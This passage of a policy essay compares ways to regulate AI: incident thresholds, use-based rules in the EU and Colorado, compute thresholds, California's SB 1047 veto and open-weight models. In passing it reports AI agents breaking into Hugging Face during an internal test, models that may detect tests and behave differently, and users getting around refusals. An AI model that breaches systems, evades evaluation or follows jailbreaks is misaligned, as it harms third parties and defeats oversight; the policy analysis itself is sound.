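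The American laws might not cover the case if the pathogen killed 40 people and seriously injured nobody else, because the harm would be too small to meet their definition of catastrophic risk. On the most natural reading, the developer wouldn't have to report it, because nobody stole the model's weights or lost control of the model. A state's lawyers might argue that a risk of mass death had materialised on a smaller scale, and the wording doesn't clearly rule this out. In the EU, the developer would have to report even a single death.

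| Test | Hiring system | $40 million break-in | Pathogen that kills 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: systemic risk | Only if it meets the general definition | Yes | Yes |
| EU: serious incident | Yes, if the rejections breach rights law | Probably | Yes |
| Three states: catastrophic risk | No | Only if it shows a risk of much greater harm | Yes, if the help was expert-level |
| Three states: critical safety incident | No | Only if the agents deceived the developer and showed a greater catastrophic risk | Yes, on the same condition |
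| FRONTIER Act: catastrophic risk | No | Only if it shows a risk of much greater harm | Yes, if the help was not publicly available |
| FRONTIER Act: critical safety incident | No | Yes, as a loss of control | Yes, on the same condition |

### Is the bar too high?

A number gives developers and officials something definite to plan around. Without one, there can be months of argument, as there were over the EU Code. A high number also keeps a law narrow, so the few people who can test for dangerous abilities don't spend their time on harms that other agencies already handle. Narrow laws are also easier to pass, as California found after the veto of SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after that veto, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". The report was mostly discussing which developers and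 models a law should cover, but much the same is true of harms.

The main drawback of defining harm by the size of a single incident is that slow or widely spread harm may never count. If fraudsters used chatbots to steal $5,000 from each of a million people, the victims would lose $5 billion, more than many single disasters cost, but the law might treat each theft as a separate incident. Legislators could add together related incidents over a year, though they would then have to define "related". A casualty count also depends too much on luck. The same attack with the same model might kill 40 people in a town with a good hospital and 60 in a town without one.

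Both objections apply more to reporting than to planning. A model that can help someone make a contagious pathogen could contribute to thousands of deaths, so its developer has to prepare for that whether the threshold is 50 deaths or 500. After an attack, however, the exact threshold can determine whether the developer reports it to the government. It therefore makes sense to keep a high threshold for the expensive duties and set a lower one for reports, which cost much less. Bommasani and his co-authors gave another reason for reporting: even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm.

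The FRONTIER Act moves in this direction, but its test may be too loose because it doesn't define loss of control. A cautious company might report every agent that deleted the wrong file, and officials could miss the serious cases among thousands of trivial ones. A modest threshold for property damage, say $10 million, would cover the $40 million break-in without requiring those reports, but it would also miss an escape that did no harm but ought to worry people.

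California has no regular process for revisiting these numbers. Its Department of Technology must recommend changes each year to the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but it doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. In New York and Illinois, the agencies that receive incident reports can recommend changes to any part of the law.

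## Should rules apply to how AI is used?

Once legislators have defined the harm they want to prevent, they have to decide what the rule should apply to. A use-based law applies to the task that someone gives an AI system. Under such a law, using a program to rank job applicants creates legal duties because the ranking affects who gets hired, whether the program runs on a frontier model or a small statistical one.

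### How the EU and Britain regulate uses

The EU's AI Act is the fullest example of rules on how AI is used. It lists uses of AI and sorts them by how much harm they could do. It bans a few, puts detailed duties on the risky ones, requires disclosure for some others and leaves the rest to ordinary law. The European Commission proposed these tiers in 2021, and the final law kept them, with some changes, after three years of negotiation.

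| Tier | Example | Proposal of 2021 | Final Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | Scoring people on their social behaviour, then treating them badly in unrelated matters | Ban for public authorities | Ban for companies too |
| High risk | Ranking job applicants | Duties for every listed use | Exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those doing a narrow clerical task, but never for systems that profile people |
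| Transparency | A customer-service chatbot | Duty to tell people they are talking to a machine | The same, plus a duty on makers of generative systems to mark their output as artificial |
| Minimal risk | A spam filter | No duties for this use | The same |

Most of the duties apply to the high-risk tier. Before first selling a program that ranks job applicants, a company must look for foreseeable risks, check that its training data is suitable, write technical documentation and design the program so that a person can oversee it. The company can usually certify its own compliance. An employer that uses the program must follow the instructions, assign someone competent to oversee it and tell applicants about it. None of these duties apply if the employer uses the same underlying model to correct the grammar in a staff newsletter.

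Britain has no such list. It leaves the ranking program to the regulators that already enforce equality and data protection law, and nobody has to classify the program before an employer uses it. These regulators can still find problems. The Information Commissioner's Office audited several recruitment tools and reported in 2024 that some were guessing applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names. But it audited companies that had agreed to take part, and a company with something to hide could have declined. The EU's approach reaches companies that would rather not cooperate, but it requires paperwork from many that have done nothing wrong.

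### The case for regulating uses

As the British white paper argued, the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A reader is annoyed if it leaves a goal out of a football report, but a patient may die if it leaves a penicillin allergy out of their notes. A test of the model alone can't distinguish these cases, because the model makes the same mistake in both. A health regulator can distinguish them, and it already knows how hospitals work.

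Existing law also covers much of the misconduct that people worry about. Fraud is illegal whether or not a chatbot wrote the email. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, enacted in 2026, makes explicit that using automated decision-making technology is no defence to a charge of discrimination.

The other argument is that rules on use are fairer to developers of general tools. A developer with millions of customers can't supervise them all, and if it had to answer for everything they did, it might refuse to sell to hospitals or schools. The Colorado law therefore makes a developer liable for discrimination only when a customer used its product in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. If an employer buys a typing test and uses the results to judge applicants' honesty, the employer is responsible.

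IBM, France, Germany and Italy made similar arguments in 2023. Whether to regulate AI itself or only its uses was still in dispute at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). It referred to the design and development of AI as well as its use, so it didn't commit anyone to either view.

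### Do criminals make use-based rules pointless?

People who plan to use AI to commit a crime won't carry out a risk assessment first. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), describes a scenario in which AI agents commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Under a purely use-based system, the police would have to deal with each fraud, while the model's developer might have little or no duty to prevent them. Ball thought it unjust to leave taxpayers with the whole cost, but he still wanted illegal uses to be policed mainly by enforcing existing law after the fact.

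One reply is that criminals usually have to go through honest businesses, which rules can bind. Since October 2024 Britain has made banks and other payment firms reimburse most victims who are tricked into transferring money, up to £85,000 a claim. This gives the firms a reason to stop suspicious payments, whether a person or an AI agent tricked the victim. Such rules would work against many of Ball's 10,000 frauds, but they work less well where a criminal needs no bank or supplier, as when someone runs a hacking agent from his own computer.

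Ball also criticised use-based laws for placing too heavy a burden on people who obey them. Many such laws apply before any harm occurs and add procedures to the duties that firms already have. His examples were Colorado's original 2024 AI law and the fundamental rights assessments that the EU requires from some deployers. He argued that this paperwork avoids the difficult question of what responsible use of AI looks like in a given industry. He said regulators should answer that question themselves with measurable standards. For a hiring program, that might be a maximum difference in error rates between groups of applicants. He accepted that some uses merit an assessment in advance.

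### Can deployers fix faults in someone else's model?

A hospital that buys an AI system can't inspect its training data or retrain the model. Ball listed several tasks that only a frontier model's developer could take primary responsibility for, including checking the training data for security flaws and making the model resist users who try to get around its safeguards.

Defenders of use-based rules can reply that a deployer can refuse a product even if it can't repair it. An employer can test a hiring program on old applications and buy another one if the results look biased. A law can also make developers share what they know. Colorado will require them to give deployers instructions for human review and a description of the product's intended uses, known limitations and kinds of training data.

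These duties leave a gap for general-purpose models. They apply to a developer only if it marketed, configured or licensed its product for important decisions about people. The maker of a general chatbot can avoid them by not selling it for that purpose and forbidding such uses in its terms. An employer who ranks applicants with the chatbot anyway probably still has to notify them, because the exemption for chatbots no longer applies once "a person" intends one for such a decision. But that employer will have none of the documentation and is the least likely to know what the model gets wrong.

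Use-based rules might even make developers less careful. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) built a mathematical model of a developer and a specialist firm that adapts the developer's product. In the simplest version, the developer chooses how safe to make the product, and the specialist can then make it safer. The two firms share revenue, which rises with the final level of safety, and each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

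A simple example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each unit of safety brings in $4, which two firms split equally, and adding x units costs a firm x² dollars. Without any rule, each firm adds one unit, because any more would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue. The product ends up with two units of safety, and each firm makes $3.

Now suppose a law requires the specialist's finished product to have 1.8 units. The developer can add nothing, knowing that the specialist will have to supply all 1.8. The developer makes $3.60. The specialist makes 36 cents, which is still better than leaving the market. The product is less safe than it would have been without the law. (These numbers hold the split of revenue fixed, whereas the firms in the paper bargain over it.)

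Laufer and colleagues found that this happens only when the rule is weak and applies to specialists alone. A suitable minimum for both firms avoids it and can leave both better off. Their result is theoretical and uses no data from real companies. It assumes that a regulator can measure safety on a single scale and that specialists always comply. A real developer may also worry about its reputation, or about losing customers who don't want to do all the safety work. Still, the paper gives good reason to doubt that a light rule on deployers is automatically better than no rule.

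### Can legislators list the uses of a general model?

A law that sorts AI by purpose is hard to apply to a chatbot that has no particular purpose. In one evening, a person might ask the same chatbot for a recipe, advice about a lease and comfort after a bereavement. The Colorado law also had to exclude 14 kinds of technology by name, including calculators and spell-checkers.

A legislature can name the kinds of decisions it wants to regulate without listing every use of AI. Colorado chose seven areas: education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare, and essential government services. Its law doesn't have to cover uses outside those areas, such as asking an AI for a recipe.

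Harms that nobody expected are harder to handle. The Commission's 2021 proposal would mainly have required a general chatbot to identify itself as a machine, and few legislators were then thinking about people using one as a therapist. Colorado has dealt with that use separately. According to the legislative analyst Dhivahari Vivek (2026), in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, the state passed one law in 2026 restricting AI in psychotherapy and another on chatbots that talk to minors, with provisions on suicide prevention.

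Adding uses to the list one at a time can work when the early harms are small enough to learn from. The European Commission can add uses without a new law, but only within the eight areas already on the AI Act's high-risk list. Updating the list after a harm occurs gives little protection if the first occurrence might kill thousands of people.

### What if the harm comes before any use?

Use-based laws mostly begin to apply when a company sells an AI system or starts using it. The EU Act exempts research and testing before that point, except for tests in real-world conditions. Colorado's law doesn't cover a developer that uses its system only for research and not to make important decisions about people. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Most of them were copies of a model that the company never planned to release, so no list of products or services would have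 included them.

Someone who favours use-based rules could answer that a test is a use too. Governments regulate dangerous experiments in biology laboratories, and they could classify running agents with hacking skills on computers that might reach the internet as a high-risk use. This would have been a sensible rule in July. However, very few companies run such tests, and an inspector would need to know what a model can do to decide whether a test was dangerous. In practice this would be a rule about powerful models and the companies that build them, even if it were written as a rule about uses.

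### Why did the EU and Colorado delay their laws?

The EU's bans on particular uses took effect in February 2025. The duties for high-risk uses were supposed to follow in August 2026 for listed uses, such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. Less than a week before the August 2026 deadline, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the two deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready.

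The Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models, which many governments and companies had considered the less practical idea, started on time in August 2025. One likely reason is that only a few developers make such models. The high-risk duties, by contrast, will apply to employers, banks, schools and public offices across 27 countries, and officials had to work out what "suitable data" or "human oversight" means in each setting.

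Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect. According to Route Fifty's *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law* (2026), the original would have required developers and deployers to assess risks, take reasonable steps to prevent discrimination and publish details of how they used AI in decisions on matters such as jobs and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it "with reservations". He complained that it created "a complex compliance regime" and regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent" (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2024). The second complaint is odd as applied to hiring, because American courts have held employers responsible for some unintended discrimination since 1971.

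Technology companies and investors also objected, while consumer advocates thought the law too weak. In 2025, legislators twice failed to agree on changes and postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, as KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) recounted. Polis then set up a working group, as the state's Chamber of Commerce had recommended.

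Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the federal government moved to join the case two weeks later. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the Constitution by making companies prevent unintended differences between races or sexes, while exempting programs designed to increase diversity. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. The lawsuit added pressure, but it can't be the main reason for the change, because Polis had been asking for a revision since the day he signed the law and his working group started months before xAI sued.

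He signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. An employer that uses software to help choose staff will have to notify applicants, and a prominent link on its application page is enough. If the employer rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. The applicant can then correct factual errors in her data, though not the score itself, and ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to overturn the decision. The employer has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

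The new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programme and the impact assessments, according to The National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both versions, told KUNC (2026) that the replacement was "more of a notice bill". A notice may be enough for an applicant with a wrong date on her record. But an applicant whom a program marked down for her age sees only her own rejection, and only the employer or the developer can compare thousands of rejections to find the pattern. The new law does not require either of them to do so in advance, though the threat of a discrimination suit may persuade some employers to. Colorado has removed much of the paperwork that Ball disliked without adopting the measurable standards he wanted instead.

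Colorado's new law reaches further than the old one in one respect, because it has no exemption for small businesses. It also covers more than California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California's rules apply only when software substantially replaces human judgment, so a company can avoid them by having a qualified person review each result. In Colorado the software need only affect the outcome. When California's rules do apply, they require more than Colorado's. In many cases a business must let people either opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human afterwards, though the business chooses which to offer.

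Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the state's new duties. Fines run up to $20,000 per violation, according to The National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026), but until 2030 most companies will get 60 days to fix a violation first if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would need two-fifths of one full-time employee.

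## Should rules apply to the models themselves?

A law on hiring or lending has no effect on a dangerous model until someone uses the model to hire or lend. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and 22 other researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argued that governments should step in earlier for the most capable models. They based their case on three problems.

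A model can have dangerous abilities that nobody expected. Abilities such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian have sometimes improved abruptly as developers added data and compute, though some researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Users also discover abilities after release. For example, they found that a model solves more problems if they ask it to reason step by step.

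Developers struggle to make a released model safe. They can train it to refuse harmful requests, but users find wording that gets around the refusals. The harm also often depends on facts that nobody can know while building the model, such as whether an advertiser or a propagandist will use a persuasive paragraph it writes.

Finally, models can spread beyond their developers. Training one of the best models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running it cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build one. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted the weights on public websites. The next month Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although later work suggested that such imitations fall short of the original.

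These problems make each other worse. A developer that discovered an unexpected ability in its model could withdraw the model if nobody else had a copy, and the copies would matter less if their safeguards held.

Under such rules, a developer would have to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, check whether people could control it, and let outside experts examine it. The results would determine whether the developer released the model freely, with safeguards or not at all. After release, the developer would run a lighter assessment, perhaps every three months, and keep the ability to withdraw the model quickly. To know what developers were doing, regulators would need reports from them and protection for whistleblowers.

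Anderljung and colleagues also considered requiring a licence to release a frontier model, and perhaps another to develop one, because someone might steal a model or its developer might use it internally before release. They compared the development licence to the special certificate that experimental aircraft need even for test flights. Like Sam Altman, they were thinking of future models, and thought licences for the models of 2023 might be an excessive burden. They acknowledged that their plan assumes capable models will stay expensive to train. If millions of people could build one, governments would do better to regulate uses and strengthen defences.

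The group defined frontier models as those that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and conceded that this was too vague for a law. Two months later, Davies and Birtwistle raised the same problem. They wrote that there was no agreed way to tell whether a model was at the frontier, and that some people in the industry claimed no model then in use qualified. A legislature that wants to regulate frontier models therefore needs a definition based on something it can measure.

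### How does a law pick out a model?

The EU's AI Act first classifies models by how general they are. A general-purpose model, in the definition quoted by *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of tasks, and can be built into many other products. The Act then singles out general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model belongs in this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because both judgements take time, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations.

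Anyone who knows a language model's size and the amount of text in its training data can estimate that number. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each of the model's parameters (its weights) takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. In training, the computer then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, and this takes about twice as much work, or four more operations. The total is six for each parameter and token:

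training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, calls this the standard approximation. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a fraction of their parameters, so for these models the formula uses only those "active" parameters.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 4.05 × 10^11 by 1.56 × 10^13 gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the training budget in Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That is almost four times the EU's threshold but well below the 10^26 in President Biden's revoked order. To reach 10^26, Meta would have needed to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

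Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters. Training a model with that many takes 6 × 4.9 × 10^10 operations per token, so it reaches 10^25 operations only after about 34 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Meta used. Some developers train on that much text. Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens for its small Qwen3 models.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
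|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Hypothetical model | 49 billion | 30 trillion | 8.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Hypothetical model | 49 billion | 36 trillion | 1.06 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

The two hypothetical models would probably be about equally dangerous, but only one is above the EU's threshold. Any numerical limit has this effect near the boundary, and it matters more when the duties on one side are much heavier.

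A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack. Developers of general-purpose models of any size must document them and have a copyright policy. A model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but a model below it is not presumed to be free of that risk. A developer can contest the presumption. For example, a company that spent 2 × 10^25 operations on poor data and got a mediocre model could try to persuade the Commission that it poses no systemic risk.

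The Act's definition leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. This would probably exclude the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a model-based law can have the same gap as a use-based one. Anderljung and colleagues had argued for covering development partly for this reason. The American state laws come closer to that proposal, because they define catastrophic risk to include risks from models that a developer uses internally.

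### Does compute still show which models are dangerous?

One of the 24 researchers, Sara Hooker, became a leading critic of compute thresholds. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she asked whether bigger models are always better and whether a model's risks change at some amount of compute. She ran the research laboratory of Cohere, a company that builds language models. Cohere used her essay in its policy paper, *The Limits of Thresholds*, to argue for thresholds that change over time and for clearer rules on counting operations.

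Heim and Koessler (2024) gave the fullest defence in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agreed with Hooker that compute is a very crude measure of risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors, fewer errors tend to make it more capable, and greater capability tends to make it more dangerous, but there are exceptions at every step. They therefore wanted regulators to use compute only as an "initial filter" to decide which models deserve a closer look. The EU does something similar with online platforms, which must assess their systemic risks once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU.

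Compute has other advantages as a filter besides being known before training starts. A cloud company can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design. Developers also can't easily cheat, because cutting compute while keeping the same methods produces a worse model. With a filter based on test scores, a developer might lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model much less capable. Checks on compute are still mostly hypothetical, though. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify the figures that developers report.

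Better training methods make compute thresholds less effective over time. Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues reported that training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer can match an older model with a tenth of its compute after about two and a half years. A model trained now could match one that barely crossed the EU's threshold in 2024 and still fall well below that threshold.

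As computing gets cheaper and training runs get larger, more models cross any fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a 10^25 run cost only about $7 million in 2024, on rather optimistic assumptions about chip rental. They knew of one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported crossing the threshold, and believed a handful of others had crossed it too. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26.

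Rising efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, but the growing number of models is a reason to raise it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a proposal to move the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but the Act has no formula for doing so.

**Training after the main run** has become more important than Heim and Koessler expected. In late 2024, developers learned to use it to make models reason at length before answering. Heim and Koessler had recommended ignoring it when counting compute, because it usually added only about 1 per cent to the total and companies repeat it many times on the same model. The preamble to the AI Act, by contrast, includes fine-tuning in the count.

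Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that the new methods could cut the compute needed for the main run by a factor of about ten. For example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on the main run and $2 million on later training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on the main run and the same $2 million on later training. Epoch AI stressed that these figures were rough. It concluded that GPT-5 had probably taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5, despite beating it at many useful tasks. It expected the next generation to use more compute again, as OpenAI learned to apply the methods to larger models.

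This weakens a reply that defenders of thresholds used to make. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* pointed out that the best language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. By September 2025 that was no longer reliably true. But GPT-5's example doesn't show that the best models were escaping the EU's threshold. Epoch AI also found that most of the leading models released since GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute. Its usual estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^25, which would put most of these models below 6 × 10^25. The EU's threshold of 10^25 could still catch them, but raising it to 10^26 would have excluded most of them.

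**Distillation**, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, makes it unclear which compute regulators should count. The AI Act's preamble includes the compute used to generate that output but not the much larger amount used to train the larger model, so the total could still be small. If regulators counted that training too, even the Stanford researchers' $600 imitation would be assigned most of the compute of the OpenAI model it learned from.

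**Computing at run time** doesn't count towards training-compute thresholds. A model can spend thousands of times more operations on a hard question than on an easy one, and often answers better as a result. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it. But a model at GPT-4's level probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times the usual compute. A law could try to include run-time computing, but whether a model was covered would then depend on how each customer used it. *Beyond Training* (2026) concluded that thresholds remain useful for screening models at the training stage but can't govern what happens afterwards.

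How much these faults matter depends on what the law requires of models above the threshold. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) distinguished rules that restrict how companies deploy a model, which need careful analysis of costs and benefits, from rules that only require a company to register it. A crude measure is good enough to trigger registration, since registering a harmless model wastes only a few hours of someone's time, but not to trigger a ban, which could destroy a business.

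### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the most ambitious American bill to regulate models based on the compute used to train them. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. It would also have covered modified versions on which someone had spent at least $10 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down completely, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes AI safety bill*. The state's attorney general would have received the safety plans and could have held developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety.

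Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions when a large model performed them.

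Newsom was right that small, specialised models could be dangerous. Training the model ESM3 on biological data took about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of SB 1047's threshold. Anderljung and colleagues described a narrow drug-discovery program that proposed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons, when researchers told it to look for them.

But this is a reason to regulate some small models as well, not to exempt large ones. Biden's order set a lower threshold for biological models, but Heim and Koessler doubted that this would work, because biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general models and too many laboratories could afford to build them. They also thought data quality mattered more than compute. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argued that the European Commission could instead designate ESM3 individually,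 even though it falls below the 10^25 threshold.

Newsom's complaint about settings is less persuasive for the dangers SB 1047 was meant to address. The setting matters a great deal when a program judges job applicants, but a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous whatever setting its owner intended it for. The bill's main duties applied to the developer when it trained the model, so a firm that used the model for a basic function, such as summarising emails, had nothing to do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, summed up most of those duties as having a safety policy, telling the government what it was and following it.

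A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. It adds a revenue test for the heavier duties and mostly requires transparency. It doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down. Newsom may have objected more to SB 1047's requirements than to how it determined which models to cover. Bommasani and colleagues had advised legislators to make it possible to replace the compute measure itself, not just the threshold, as the technology changed.

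### Thresholds based on what a model can do

If the worry is that a model can help a novice make a virus, it seems more sensible to test for that than to count the operations used in training. A capability threshold imposes duties on a model once it shows a particular dangerous ability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) compared this kind of threshold with two others. A compute threshold is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger. A risk threshold, such as a maximum probability of a certain number of deaths, is closest to what people care about but depends on estimates that nobody can yet make reliably. Capability thresholds fall somewhere between the two.

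The difficulty is in testing what a model can do. Suppose a law applied strict duties to any model that doubled a novice's odds of success at the laboratory work needed to build a virus. The trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues took eight weeks and was too small to detect a doubling reliably. By the time the results appeared, developers had replaced the models. Written tests are faster but seem to overstate how much a model helps in practice. Testers can also miss an ability because they didn't give the model the right tools or prompts, or because it detected the test and behaved differently.

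A developer also has to know before training, when there is no model to test, whether it needs better security against theft. Heim and Koessler therefore wanted regulators to use both compute and tests. Compute would determine which developers had to notify the government, run tests and take some precautions. The test results would then determine which precautions had to stay and which were unnecessary and could be dropped. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the industry's own Frontier Model Forum, similarly described compute as at best an initial filter.

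The EU roughly follows this approach. It uses compute to decide which models belong in the systemic-risk group, and the code of practice then asks their developers to define measurable tiers of risk and say which would be unacceptable. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticized the code for giving too little guidance on how to turn these requirements into a working system. More detail would make it easier to tell whether a developer had complied, but detailed rules go out of date. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues recommended starting with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe, and adding specific rules as regulators learn more. They warned that this works only if someone watches developers closely in the meantime, because a company left to interpret a vague duty will tend to choose a convenient meaning.

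### Should open-weight models have different rules?

Most of the duties that Anderljung and colleagues proposed for after release depend on the developer still controlling the model. If the developer discovers a new danger, it can add a filter, restrict access or switch the model off. A developer that has published the weights can't do any of this to copies that others have downloaded. It can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one will keep it. They can also fine-tune the model on their own computers so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Even a good test before publication can't show that the weights will stay safe, because somebody may later find a technique or tool that makes them more capable.

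Anderljung and colleagues nevertheless called open release potentially "an important public good". It makes AI cheaper and lets outside researchers study large models, which helps the public hold developers to account. It can also help with security, as when Hugging Face relied on Chinese open-weight models to investigate the July attack. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers delay publishing potentially dangerous frontier models until they could show that publishing them was safe. Security researchers do something similar when they keep a software flaw secret until the company responsible has had time to fix it.

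Defenders of open models often answer with a test of "marginal risk", which Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out in 2024. It measures how much more harm people could do with an open model than they already could with search engines, textbooks and closed models, after allowing for existing defences. If a model gives criminal instructions that anyone can find in a library, restricting it would have drawbacks and prevent little harm. A Commerce Department agency used the same idea that July when it advised Biden's government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them yet.

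The right comparison depends on the decision. The virus trial measured what AI added beyond the internet. A regulator deciding whether a company may publish a model's weights needs to know what publication adds, which means comparing the open model with a closed one whose filters are working. The trial switched most of those filters off, so it didn't make that comparison. Closed models aren't perfectly safe either, since users get around their filters and thieves may steal their weights.

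The test can also mislead if people apply it to one release at a time. Suppose ten companies publish models, each slightly more useful to an attacker than the last. Every release passes when compared with the one before, but the total increase may be large. Regulators could avoid this by also measuring each model against a fixed starting point, though they would have to decide what to do about a dangerous ability that is already public.

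The AI Act gives open-source models a partial exemption. To qualify, a model must have both published weights and a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk.

| Duty under the AI Act | Closed model without systemic risk | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for authorities and for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
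| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

This is a reasonable compromise for small models, since firms that build on an open model can inspect much of it. The last row is harder to apply to open models. The Act doesn't forbid a company from publishing a model like Llama 3.1 405B, but a duty to protect the weights from theft has little point once anyone can download them. The developer may also never hear of an incident involving a copy on someone else's computer. Developers of open models therefore have to do most of the work of evaluating and reducing risk before publication.

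SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to switch off their models, but only those they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Without that limit, hardly anyone could have published a covered model, because nobody can recall every copy. But the limit would also have exempted the copies that were hardest to stop.

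Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, which gives regulators some time. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that open models small enough to run on a personal computer match the abilities of frontier models in less than a year. If that continues, rules that apply only to the first company to develop a dangerous ability will delay its spread by months. That delay is still useful if people use it to repair software or improve screening for dangerous DNA orders. For example, maintainers of the software in which Claude Mythos Preview found flaws may have less than a year to fix them before similar abilities are free to download.

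## Should rules apply to the companies that build the models?

Rules on uses and rules on models can both miss what a company does with a model it never releases. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the company itself. Under their proposal, frontier AI laws would apply to a developer because of its size or spending, whatever its models are like. Ball had already criticised use-based laws for their paperwork.

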